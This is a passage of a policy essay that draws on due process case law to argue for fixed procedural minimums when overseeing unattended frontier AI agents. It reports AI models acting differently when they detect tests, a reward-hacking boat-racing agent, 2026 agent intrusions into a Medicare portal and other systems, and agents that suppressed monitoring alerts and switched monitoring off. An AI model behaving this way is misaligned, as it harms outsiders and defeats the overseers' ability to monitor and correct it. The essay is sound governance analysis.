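Nine days after the *Hamdi* judgment, the Defense Department set up Combatant Status Review Tribunals for the foreigners it was holding at Guantánamo Bay. *Hamdi* concerned a citizen, but on the same day the Court had allowed Guantánamo prisoners to petition federal courts, and the government needed a process it could defend in those courts. Following O'Connor's outline, the tribunals gave each prisoner a summary of the grounds for holding him and let him answer it before three officers who had played no part in his capture or interrogation.

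The tribunals formally had all three parts of the core, but the summary left out classified evidence, which the officers could read and rely on. The prisoner had no lawyer, only a "personal representative" from the military who had no duty of confidentiality to him. He could call witnesses if the tribunal considered them reasonably available. The tribunal accepted hearsay and presumed that the government's evidence was genuine and accurate.

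Federal judge Joyce Hens Green later described the hearing of Mustafa Ait Idir, one of six Algerians whom the United States had taken from Bosnia. The summary accused him of associating with a known member of al-Qaeda. He asked for the man's name, but the presiding officer did not know it. Ait Idir replied that he couldn't answer such a charge. He had received notice and an opportunity to reply, but he could not use either without the name.

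The tribunals heard 558 cases and cleared 38 prisoners, or about 7%. Like Iowa's single reversal, that rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. Better evidence came from *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), brought by another of the six Algerians. By then, Congress had barred Guantánamo prisoners from the ordinary courts and left them an appeal that mainly considered whether a tribunal had followed its own rules. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this appeal was not an adequate substitute for habeas corpus, the old right to make a jailer justify a detention to a judge.

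Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the risk of error was considerable even if everyone acted diligently and in good faith. A prisoner might not know the most serious allegation against him, and the right to question witnesses was of little use when the evidence was hearsay. A reviewing court therefore needed the power to weigh the evidence, to admit new evidence in the prisoner's favour and to order his release. Kennedy did not decide whether the tribunals themselves satisfied due process. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, argued that the government had supplied what *Hamdi* required and that the Court should have let the new appeal process operate before ruling it inadequate.

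That November a trial judge, Richard Leon, examined the evidence against all six men, whom the tribunals had classified as enemy combatants. He ordered the release of five, including Boumediene and Ait Idir, because the case against them rested on one unnamed source whose reliability he could not assess. The comparison with the tribunals is imperfect because the government had dropped its most serious allegation, a plot against an embassy, before Leon's hearing. Still, a reviewer with power to test the evidence reached the opposite result for five of the six, and a check on whether the tribunals had followed their rules would probably not have exposed the weak evidence.

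### Friendly's list

Between *Wolff* and *Mathews*, the federal appeals judge Friendly (1975) listed the elements of a fair hearing in *Some Kind of Hearing*, roughly in order of importance, starting with an unbiased tribunal. The table below compares these elements with the four judgments. It follows Ballotpedia's order and omits the keeping of a record.

| Element | Welfare (*Goldberg*) | Parole (*Morrissey*) | Prison discipline (*Wolff*) | Citizen detainees (*Hamdi*) |
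|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased tribunal | Yes | Yes | Staff committee accepted | Yes, possibly military |
| Notice and grounds | Yes | Yes, written | Yes, 24 hours ahead | Yes |
| Chance to argue against the action | Yes, orally | Yes, in person | Yes | Yes |
| Own evidence and witnesses | Yes | Yes | Only where safe | Fair chance to rebut |
| Knowledge of opposing evidence | Yes | Yes | Mainly afterwards, in writing | Factual basis only |
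| Cross-examination | Yes | Unless good cause to refuse | No | Hearsay may replace witnesses |
| Decision only on evidence presented | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Lawyer | If the recipient finds one | Left open | No | Yes |
| Statement of reasons | Yes, brief | Yes, written | Yes, written | Not listed |

The top three elements appear in every column, although *Wolff* weakened the first. Friendly wrote after three of the four judgments, so his order partly describes what courts had already done, and only *Hamdi*, decided later, tests it. His order also doesn't explain why courts required written reasons in prisons, which he ranked near the bottom, but not cross-examination. The likely explanation is that a step of modest value that disrupts nothing is easier to require everywhere than a more valuable one that may get a witness hurt.

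Friendly did not want courts to require the whole list. According to Parkin, he thought *Goldberg* had imposed a courtroom model on welfare offices too early, when they might have tried an investigative model in which the official gathers the facts. He also proposed requiring fewer other safeguards in a hearing the more independent the decision-maker was of the agency.

### Why a flexible guarantee needs a floor

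The Court has often said that due process is flexible and calls for whatever protections the situation demands. Redish and Marshall (1986), in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process*, warned that if judges apply this flexibility by balancing every step against its cost, a person can have an undoubted right to due process and yet receive no procedure at all. They also expected the balancing to favor less procedure. The cost of a hearing is certain and visible in a budget, but nobody can point to the mistakes it prevents.

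Their remedy was to keep certain values constant and let the steps vary. They thought only one step was necessary in every case: a decision by someone independent. They argued that a hearing without a lawyer or oral argument might still be fair, but that notice and cross-examination don't help a person whose judge has already decided. They cited *Dr. Bonham's Case* from 1610, in which London's College of Physicians had imprisoned a doctor under a law that let it fine people and keep half the money. Sir Edward Coke ruled that the College could not judge a case in which it had a stake.

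Redish and Marshall went further and suggested that, in extreme circumstances, an independent decision-maker might be enough. The Guantánamo tribunals make that doubtful. Although the officers were arguably not truly independent, since their superiors had already called the prisoners enemy combatants, a judge with lifetime tenure would also have struggled with a file that didn't name the supposed associate, because being independent gives a judge less reason to ignore evidence but doesn't provide missing evidence.

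### Procedures that nobody revisits

A flexible list should also change when the facts do, but Parkin found that this rarely happens. Welfare hearings in 2012 looked almost the same as those of the 1970s, although Congress had rewritten the programme in 1996, computers had begun to cut off people's benefits automatically and free lawyers had become scarce. Many recipients now had jobs, so attending a hearing could mean missing work. Parkin's evidence that the hearings themselves had not changed is thin, as it includes an interview with one lawyer who had attended them in five decades, but the court records he assembled are stronger.

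In 1983 a creditor had Cynthia McCahey's New York bank account frozen, though it held only welfare money that the law protected from creditors. She waited four and a half months to get the money back. In 1985 a federal appeals court weighed the *Mathews* factors and approved the state's procedure, partly because a warning in advance would let debtors hide money. By 2000, when Bernie Huggins's account was also frozen, his disability benefits arrived electronically with a label that identified them. A bank could have checked the label before freezing the account, but a trial judge held that the 1985 decision bound him.

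Another judge in the same courthouse heard nearly the same argument from Dennis Mayers and ruled in 2005 that the balance had changed, because the check would cost almost nothing. The state legislature settled the matter in 2008 by changing the law, 25 years after McCahey's account was frozen. Parkin, one of Mayers's lawyers, knew of no other due process challenges since *Mathews* that relied on changed circumstances.

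A first procedure also changes how people behave. After *Goldberg*, according to Jerry Mashaw, whose work Parkin cites, states short of money made it harder to get onto welfare and hired less qualified staff. Because hearings supposedly protected recipients, internal auditors looked for overpayments and gave little attention to underpayments. The hearing helped only people who asked for it, and to ask, they had to know that something had gone wrong and that a remedy existed, have the means to pursue it, and think it worth the trouble.

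Courts are now seldom responsible when procedures improve. In *Dialogic Due Process* (2019), Parkin described cities that pay for lawyers for poor tenants facing eviction, and agencies that send notices electronically. He wanted judges to use data from such experiments when they next weigh the three factors. He acknowledged the worry that turning one experiment into a constitutional minimum could discourage the next. The *Goldberg* hearing lends some support to that worry, but New York's bank procedure also stayed the same for decades without adding any such step. An approved procedure can become fixed whether it is demanding or lax, so review dates are still needed even when the minimum is low.

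### When courts may not add steps

In all these cases, the Constitution's due process guarantee gave judges the authority to add steps. *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) concerned minimum procedures set by Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission had adopted a general rule on how much weight to give the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, including waste, when it licensed reactors. Nobody had experience storing such waste for the thousands of years it would remain dangerous. The commission let people submit statements but did not let opponents cross-examine its experts. Its main evidence on waste was a reassuring paper from one of its own officials.

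An appeals court found these procedures inadequate for so serious a question and threw out the part of the rule on waste. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. For ordinary rulemaking, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires public notice, a chance to comment and a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that agencies may add to these steps, but courts generally may not force them to unless the Constitution requires it or the circumstances are extremely compelling.

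Rehnquist's main argument was that if judges could decide afterwards which procedure would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a trial every time, and the law's simpler method would fall out of use. The appeals court's worry was also reasonable, because comment alone gives outsiders little chance to expose a weak expert opinion. Rehnquist left judges one way to address this, which was to strike down a rule if the evidence in the record failed to support it.

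Courts will probably not add procedures that a legal minimum leaves out. The agency can add them if it has the power and the will. An AI statute that lists three steps for a new deployment should therefore state plainly that the overseer may require additional ones.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An overseer facing the unattended agent can borrow the courts' method. Before they could measure the interest, the judges started with a few steps that make mistakes easier to find, dropped those that would cause harm in the particular setting, and gave reasons that a later court could compare with new facts. *Morrissey*'s division between fact and prediction also fits. The overseer can use logs to check whether a run sent messages without permission, but deciding whether to allow another 1,000 runs requires a prediction.

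But the due process cases protect one person against the state, while AI oversight mostly protects the public against a developer. In *Goldberg*, the weaker party asked for procedure. If an overseer copies the list from those cases, the developer will get the notice, the hearing and the right to reply, because it has the application pending. The owner of a website that the agent may damage next month has the unfamiliar interest, and will get none of these protections. Some protection for the developer is still right, and the Constitution may require it where the overseer is a government agency withdrawing a licence.

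Courts could also count on the injured person to appear, since someone like Morrissey knew that he was back in prison. Outsiders often don't know that something has gone wrong, so they can't make use of a hearing. In several of the 2026 incidents, the public learned of an agent's intrusion only months later. An overseer can't notify the victims of a run that hasn't started, so someone has to speak for them before anyone knows who they are.

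*Wolff* left cross-examination to the discretion of prison officials because they knew the dangers and had a public duty to keep order. An AI developer also knows its system best, but it earns money if the deployment is approved, which puts it closer to the College of Physicians in Coke's opinion than to a warden. An overseer can accept the developer's account of how the agent works without letting the developer decide whether its own evidence is good enough.

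*Vermont Yankee* is the closest of these cases to AI oversight because an environmental group was challenging the approval of a new technology on behalf of people it might harm, many of them not yet born. The group could at least read the commission's paper on waste, whereas most of the evidence about an AI agent is in the developer's logs. An overseer who receives only a summary is in much the same position as Ait Idir when he asked for a name.

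## Choosing between a fixed minimum and a flexible standard

After listing the interests, the overseer in the agent case has to decide which of the developer's duties to fix in advance and which to leave to judgment. Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) calls standards "principles" and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Each duty can have its own place on the spectrum, which can change as people learn more. A procedural floor consists of a few duties close to the rule end.

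### The case for a floor

A clerk with no training in AI can check a log to see whether the developer tested the stop control before each run. Judging how closely a run needed to be watched takes expertise, and many of the people who have it work for developers. The overseer can therefore enforce a fixed step like this test in its first week, before it has hired any experts.

Fixed steps are also more reliable when the overseer is weak or in a hurry. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar agent and the developer wants permission by Friday. Under a flexible standard, the overseer has to argue that one more test is worth the delay. The developer can estimate what the delay would cost, but the overseer can't easily check that figure or estimate the harm the test might prevent. If the test is on a fixed list, nobody has to win that argument again. The developer's own safety staff benefit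 too, because they can tell their managers that the test is compulsory.

Talks about what a flexible standard requires usually involve only the overseer and the developer. The teacher whose chemistry wiki the agents edited would not take part and would probably not know the talks were happening. A fixed duty to label the agents' traffic with a contact address protects people like her even if nobody in the talks thinks of them.

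An overseer without a precedent also wants to set one, so it needs records it can add together. If one developer counts an intrusion only when a victim complains and another counts every attempted login, the first may report 2 intrusions in 10,000 runs and the second 40, even though their agents behave identically. Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI counted the organisations it had notified and California's attorney general counted incidents. A fixed definition would make such figures comparable, and it is most useful at the start, because nobody can recount runs whose logs the developer didn't keep.

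The main weakness of fixed steps is that a company can follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of gaming a rule. An AI model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test could defeat a fixed test in a similar way, even if nobody at the developer intended it.

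### The case for a flexible standard

Nobody yet knows which steps to require for an agent that works alone for days, and an overseer who guesses may make a poor method compulsory. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on it. By 2024, however, some research suggested that intervening in how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might be more effective. Developers bound by the rule would have had to keep using the older method and had less reason to try the newer one.

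Passing fixed tests can also make people too confident that a model is safe. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the ways in which a long-running model failed when the company tried it out internally in 2026, so a list of compulsory tests written a few months earlier would probably have missed them too.

Good practice comes partly from experimenting, and Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers are best placed to do it. These developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to the models. When a duty leaves the method open, a developer benefits from finding a better or cheaper one. For example, if the overseer allows it, a developer that uses the $20 monitor for 1,000 runs a week could save $15,000 a week by switching to a $5 monitor that catches the same failures.

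A flexible standard can also account for differences between agents. A fixed rule that a person must approve every outgoing message would burden an agent that books meeting rooms, but would not cover an agent that changes a company's payment details through a web form. Under a flexible standard, an overseer could let the booking agent work freely and require approval for the payment change.

This case depends on people learning from the trials. A developer that hides its failures may learn from them, but its competitors will repeat them, and the overseer will have no basis for deciding which methods are good enough.

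### Kaplow's cost argument

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asks when it is cheapest to work out what a duty requires. In his account, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. Research and drafting usually make a rule more expensive to create than a standard, but the people who must obey a standard have to work out what it means for them, and so does whoever judges them later.

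Write W for the extra cost of writing the rule, r for the cost of applying the rule once, s for the cost of applying the standard once and n for the number of uses. The rule is cheaper when

W + n × r < n × s, or n > W / (s − r)

Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $100,000 each time it is used, while a standard costs almost nothing to write and $600,000 per use. The rule saves $500,000 per use, so it recovers the cost of writing it after 10 uses.

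The calculation changes if the technology moves and the rule goes stale after four uses. By then the rule has saved only $2 million of its $5 million price. If the overseer has to write a new one every four uses at the full price, the rule never catches up, however many cases arise:

| Number of uses | Standard | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten after every four uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.4 million | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
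| 10 | $6 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| 20 | $12 million | $7 million | $27 million |
| 40 | $24 million | $9 million | $54 million |

Revising the rule may cost less than writing it from scratch. If each revision costs $1 million, the rule's total cost first matches the standard's after 16 uses. If each revision costs $2 million or more, it cancels all the savings from the next four uses, so the original $5 million is never recovered.

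A rule tends to go stale with time but saves money each time it is used, so the number of developers using it matters a great deal. In the agent case, the developer replaces its model every three months. If each new version counts as one use, this developer uses a rule that lasts a year four times, and the rule loses money overall. If five developers work at the same pace, they use the rule 20 times, and it saves $5 million.

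Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose meaning they will learn only later. Suppose that developers guess wrongly about the standard often enough to cause $0.3 million of extra harm per use. Each use of the rule then saves $0.8 million, and the rule pays for itself on the seventh use. If instead the rule prescribes the wrong safeguard and causes $0.5 million of extra harm per use, it saves nothing and never pays for itself. The choice can therefore depend more on harm than on drafting costs, and an overseer without precedent knows least about harm.

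Kaplow separates the timing of a command from its level of detail. A rule can be one sentence long, and a regulator can apply a vague standard through an elaborate inquiry. An overseer can therefore settle some duties in advance without writing a long code. "Try the stop control before each run" might cost a few thousand dollars to draft and would suit almost any agent, while a detailed specification for a monitoring system could cost millions and last for one version. The overseer should weigh the cost of drafting against the expected use for each duty separately.

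### How rules go stale

Rules often become outdated because they rely on a proxy, something easy to identify or measure that stands in for what the drafters care about. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by racing. The program scored more by driving in tight circles through the bonuses, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

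A poorly worded rule may cover too much or too little. In 2011, Nevada passed a law on driverless cars that defined them so broadly that the law also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the definition. In 1992, Congress made buyers of digital music recorders pay royalties, but it wrote the law for digital tape and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. An appeals court later held that an early MP3 player was exempt because it copied music from a hard drive.

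Computing power has been a troublesome proxy for decades. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million operations per second, about 436 times the original. By then people could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines would have worked, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

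For frontier AI, the usual proxy is a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compute is used as a proxy because large training runs tend to produce more capable models, and capability brings some of the dangers the government cares about. A developer can also tell before training starts whether its model will be covered.

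Two trends make the number of training operations a weaker guide to danger. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year (an illustrative rate), a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and a model that would once have been covered is now exempt. Winter and Bullock cite a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the price of computing halved every two years, that would account for only a fourfold drop, so better methods probably explain much of the rest.

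An overseer could make the same mistake with the unattended agent. Suppose the overseer requires extra monitoring for any run that lasts more than 24 hours without human contact. The developer could have an employee type "continue" every 23 hours, or split each task into shorter runs that each start from the previous run's notes. The agent would be just as unattended in practice, and the developer might have adopted either arrangement for ordinary commercial reasons.

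Winter and Bullock think the 2023 order almost certainly needed a proxy, and they don't propose abandoning proxies. They recommend stating a rule's purpose in its text and letting agencies update the rule quickly. A stated purpose would let the overseer treat the employee's typing "continue" as an evasion. But a strong purpose clause also makes the rule partly a flexible standard. The developer would have to predict how the overseer will read the purpose, which would take away some of the certainty that made the rule attractive.

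### Starting with principles and moving to rules

If rules written too early become outdated, regulators could begin with principles and add rules as they learn. Schuett and colleagues propose this for frontier AI. Legislators would start with broad duties, for example that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers carried out those duties, and might have staff permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile hire people able to judge the developers' work. As good practice became clear, regulators would turn more of it into rules.

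The chapter examines nine safety practices separately and finds that regulators could already specify some things, such as the categories of information that developers must report. It concludes that most of the other practices should be described only in abstract terms for now, even in voluntary technical standards.

The argument rests on seven assumptions, and the chapter accepts that more rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Events since 2024 bear on most of them:

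| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Still true, as long-running agents failed in ways that existing tests missed |
| Many safety practices are new | Still true, as a 2025 review of twelve developers' policies found almost no process for identifying new kinds of risk |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Partly true, though outsiders such as Transluce also found problems |
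| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Still true, as the public heard of several intrusions months late |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Still largely true of information, since most of the evidence is in developers' logs |
| Regulators can judge a practice more easily than they can prescribe one | Uncertain, especially for models that recognise tests |
| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | True of large companies, less so of the independent researcher whose agent entered WorkOS |

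Governments have partly followed this course. The European Union's AI Act places broad duties on providers of the most capable models, and a code of practice adds some detail. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Close supervision seems to have come more slowly. None of the intrusions listed earlier appears to have been discovered through a regulator's inspection. Victims, journalists, outside researchers and the developers themselves revealed them.

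Schuett and colleagues made close oversight part of their proposal. If a developer interprets a broad duty for itself and nobody can reject its interpretation, the developer is regulating itself. An overseer that adopts the principles but can't supply the supervision omits the part of the proposal meant to protect the public.

Regulation doesn't always move from principles to rules. American nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements for power plants, then moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had failed to prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome. The chapter says they could start with detailed requirements because the American military had developed nuclear technology, so regulators initially knew more than industry did. Regulators of frontier AI don't have that advantage. Even so, the nuclear case shows that rules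 written by experts can be burdensome and still fail to prevent an accident.

### Requiring a plan and leaving its content to the firm

Another approach is to require a company to plan for safety and let it choose what the plan contains. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this from the two more familiar kinds of regulation by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in. The examples here are for the unattended agent:

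| Type of regulation | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Acting | Run every agent on a separate computer with a specified filter |
| Performance-based | Output | Let no more than one run in 100,000 enter a system without permission |
| Management-based | Planning | Write down how runs could harm people, what you will do about it and how you will check that it works |

American meat inspection is an example. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff", but they often couldn't detect bacteria this way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at every stage. It then identifies the points where it can control a hazard, perhaps by cooking or chilling,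 and sets a limit for each. It must also decide how often to check the limits and what to do when the process goes outside one, and keep records of all this.

A food plant doesn't need approval for its plan before it starts. Inspectors may read the plan and records, take samples and make their own measurements, and they can find the plant in violation if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food. American regulators took a similar approach to dangerous chemicals after the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Companies that handle more than a set quantity have to analyse what could go wrong, adopt procedures to prevent it and make sure staff follow them.

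Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this kind of regulation can work well when companies differ a great deal and regulators find the results hard to measure. Both conditions apply to AI agents. The final report from a three-day run may look good and omit damage the agent did to a website on the second day, much as a contaminated carcass can look clean. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the argument for AI in general. They compare prescriptive rules to fixed roadside barriers and recommend a "leash" instead, which leaves room to move. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a Society for Risk Analysis press release about their article, gives the variety of AI systems as the reason. Coglianese and Crum add that a leash protects others only if someone keeps hold of it.

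That condition is harder to meet for AI agents than for meat processing. Food scientists already knew the main bacteria and how to kill them, so an inspector could tell when a plant had left out an obvious hazard. An agent's developer may leave out a hazard because nobody has seen it yet. It may also overlook people who aren't its customers, as OpenAI seems to have done when it planned its July 2026 hacking test. The overseer can require the developer to consider outsiders, but it can't yet tell whether the developer's list of hazards is complete.

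The record in other fields is also mixed. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, find that the method can help the environment, but that its results are "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" for it to be the main method of protection. Environmental regulators can often fall back on measuring emissions. The overseer of an agent has no equivalent measurement yet, so it has more reason to require plans, even though it can trust them less.

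### What the choice depends on

People who disagree about whether to use a fixed minimum or a flexible standard often also disagree about how competent the overseer is. Incompetence doesn't clearly favour either option, since an overseer with little expertise will write bad rules and will also be easy to mislead under a flexible standard. Schuett and colleagues answer that judging a safety practice is much easier than inventing one. This is plausible when the evidence is clear, but less so when a model may behave differently in tests and in use. An overseer with little expertise can still require steps that take no expertise to write or check, such as keeping a log, and allow fewer runs until it can judge the rest. As it hires better staff, it can safely leave more to judgment.

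The developer's incentives matter just as much, and they depend on whose interests are at stake. If the agent loses a user's files, the developer may lose the customer, so it has good reason to interpret a flexible duty of care sensibly. If the agent fills a stranger's wiki with thousands of posts, the developer may lose nothing unless somebody traces them. Fixed duties are therefore more useful for protecting outsiders than users. Schuett and colleagues point out that a developer with bad incentives might also game a rule, so bad incentives alone don't justify rules. A duty is harder to game if someone outside can check it. For example, the developer can falsify its own log of visits to a website, but the website's owner may have a separate log.

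It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. Under a flexible standard, a developer may learn only after an accident that it should have done more. That may be acceptable when a refund repairs the damage, but not when the harm is permanent. The risk of permanent harm favours setting some protections in advance, but a fixed step aimed at the wrong failure is useless. The most dependable steps, such as keeping the agent away from payment systems, limit the damage from many kinds of failure, including ones nobody has listed.

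In Kaplow's calculation, the number of cases affects the choice. For a single unusual deployment, examining the facts is better than drafting a rule that the overseer will use once. If many developers want to do the same thing, the overseer will have to answer the same questions repeatedly, and its early answers may bind it informally even if it never writes them down. If it doesn't know at first how many applications will come, it can delay the rules that take the most work to draft until it finds out. When a rule would need 10 uses to save as much work as it took to draft, the overseer loses little by waiting for the third or fourth application.

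### Fixed information and flexible safety measures

These considerations suggest a fixed minimum for some duties and a flexible standard for others. One such design fixes how the developer must produce and disclose information, and leaves the safety measures flexible. In the agent case, the developer would have to record what each run did to outside systems, write down the hazards it had considered, and report harm to outsiders within a set time. It could choose its own monitoring system and its own limits on the agent's permissions, as long as it could show they were good enough.

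By Kaplow's calculation, information duties are well suited to fixed rules. If a reporting rule costs $500,000 to write and saves $100,000 per use because the overseer no longer has to negotiate over which records it needs, the rule pays for itself after five uses. It should also last longer than a rule about safety technology, because the overseer will want to know which outside systems a run touched whatever model the developer is using. Mistakes are less dangerous too. A useless record wastes the developer's time and storage, whereas a compulsory safeguard that doesn't work may displace a better one.

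The duties may also change behaviour before anyone reads the records. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure rules as a basic form of management-based regulation when they are meant to make managers more aware of the harm their company does. A manager who has to list the outsiders an agent could reach may notice that the plan contains nothing to protect them.

Information rules still rely on proxies, and the incidents of 2026 show how one might fail. An overseer might require a report whenever an agent enters a computer system without authorisation. That rule would cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it might not cover the 17,000 posts on a wiki if the site let anyone edit it, and it would not cover the false murder tip if the Philadelphia police accepted tips from the public. A safer rule would set what the developer must record, such as every message sent and every form submitted, and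 keep the definition of a reportable incident open to revision. Nobody could read all the records from 1,000 runs a week, so the developer would keep them, and the overseer would receive totals and choose samples to inspect.

The best objection to the mixed design is that it requires records, which don't stop an agent from breaking into anything, but leaves safety measures to the developer's judgment. A complete log of the July 2026 attack would have helped OpenAI identify its agents sooner, but the attack succeeded because the isolation failed, and the design would have left isolation to OpenAI. The design also seems to require more competence than a weak overseer has. An overseer that needs a fixed minimum because it can't judge safety measures may also be unable to judge the documents that the minimum requires. A developer could then disclose everything, receive no objection and claim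 that the overseer had approved.

People other than the overseer can also use the information. Outside researchers with no guaranteed access reconstructed what the agents had done to the wiki for software developers. Insurers, injured website owners and rival developers would also have reasons to read incident reports, and some have expertise that the overseer lacks. But most of them would read the reports after the harm, so they could only help prevent later incidents.

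An overseer can prevent more harm by deciding in advance whether a developer may proceed without its response. If a developer may proceed unless the overseer objects, an understaffed overseer will approve nearly everything by default. If the developer needs a written decision with reasons, the staff shortage delays the deployment instead, which gives the developer an incentive to explain its evidence clearly and perhaps to support better funding for the overseer. Delay has drawbacks for users too, so requiring a written decision is easier to justify for an agent that can move money than for one that only reads public pages.

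The objection also shows that some safety measures belong in the fixed minimum alongside the records, especially where the harm would be hard to undo. These measures meet the same tests as the information duties because they are easy to write, easy to check and likely to suit the next model. Examples include a tested stop control and a limit on how many runs may be in progress at once. The developer would still choose how to build the stop control, and the overseer could raise the limit without rewriting the rest of the minimum.

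## Writing the minimum for a frontier AI deployment

The overseer of the unattended agent now has to write down its fixed steps. Developers, lawyers and safety researchers could suggest dozens of reasonable ones, but a minimum that included them all would take months to draft, and only the largest companies could follow it. Four tests help shorten the list.

### Four tests for a fixed step

1. The step is worth having whatever the unfamiliar interest proves to be worth.
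2. An inspector can check compliance without fine judgment.
3. Nobody can supply the step afterwards.
4. The step costs little next to the deployment.

The first test is needed because the overseer can't say how much outsiders stand to lose. A log of what the agent did passes, since the developer also needs it to find out why a run lost a customer's files. A duty to notify outsiders after harming them passes because it puts almost no burden on a developer whose agents harm nobody. The burden grows only as outsiders turn out to have more to lose.

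The second test is that two clerks reading the same file should agree on whether the developer complied. The requirement to "keep adequate records" fails this test, but "keep every outgoing message for two years" passes.

The third test separates urgent steps from ones that can wait. Asking for logs is urgent because without them the overseer will have no record of the first month's runs, while a better risk analysis can be requested next month.

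The fourth test requires some arithmetic, shown here with illustrative figures. If each run produces 200 megabytes of records, 1,000 runs a week produce about 20,800 gigabytes in two years. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about $5,000 a year, or 10 cents a run. Reading them costs far more. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of past activity for misbehaviour. The minimum can therefore require the developer to keep all the records, but not to have people read them all.

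### Applying the tests

| Candidate step | Worth having at any value of the interest | Easy to check | Impossible to supply later | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits on the agent | Yes | Yes, if they name tools and actions | Yes | Yes |
| Retained logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | To store, not to read |
| Named person who can stop it | Yes | Yes, by trying | Yes | Depends on the number of runs |
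| Notice to the overseer | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Notice to harmed outsiders | Yes | Only with a list of triggers | Partly | Yes |
| Written reasons | Yes | Their existence, not their quality | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Yes | Only in part | Yes | Yes |

Most of the steps work only if the overseer words them carefully. For example, an overseer can't rely on a log that the agent can edit. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The overseer should therefore specify in the minimum both where the developer keeps the log and what goes into it.

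Whenever runs are in progress, someone who can stop them has to be awake. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people. If each costs $200,000 a year, the developer pays $1 million, or about $19 for each of its 52,000 annual runs. That is tolerable if a run sells for several hundred dollars. A start-up with 20 runs a week would pay about $960 a run for the same coverage, and might do better to pause its agents overnight. The minimum should allow either arrangement.

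Reasons pass the third test because people who explain a decision after an accident tend to make their reasoning sound better than it was. A dated page written before the accident is better evidence, even if it's a poor one. An inspector can check that the page exists and answers the set questions, but the quality of the answers should be judged under the flexible standard.

An appeal fails the third test, since a tribunal can hear one late. The minimum should still include an appeal route because it has to exist before a dispute arises. Otherwise, the developer would depend on the overseer, its opponent in the dispute, agreeing to create one.

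Staff protection is the hardest to check, because deciding whether a manager demoted an engineer for reporting a fault or for poor work takes judgment. The overseer can set fixed requirements around that judgment: a way for staff to reach the overseer without going through managers, no contract terms that forbid such contact, and a written explanation whenever the developer dismisses or demotes someone within a year of a report.

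### The Medicare portal and the need for a deadline

The hard part of requiring notice to harmed outsiders is deciding when the notice period starts. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of a public product was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament.

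The agent had found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Ministers called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It took 97 days for the public to find out, and the delay had four parts:

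| Period (Australian dates) | Length | What was happening | What might have shortened it |
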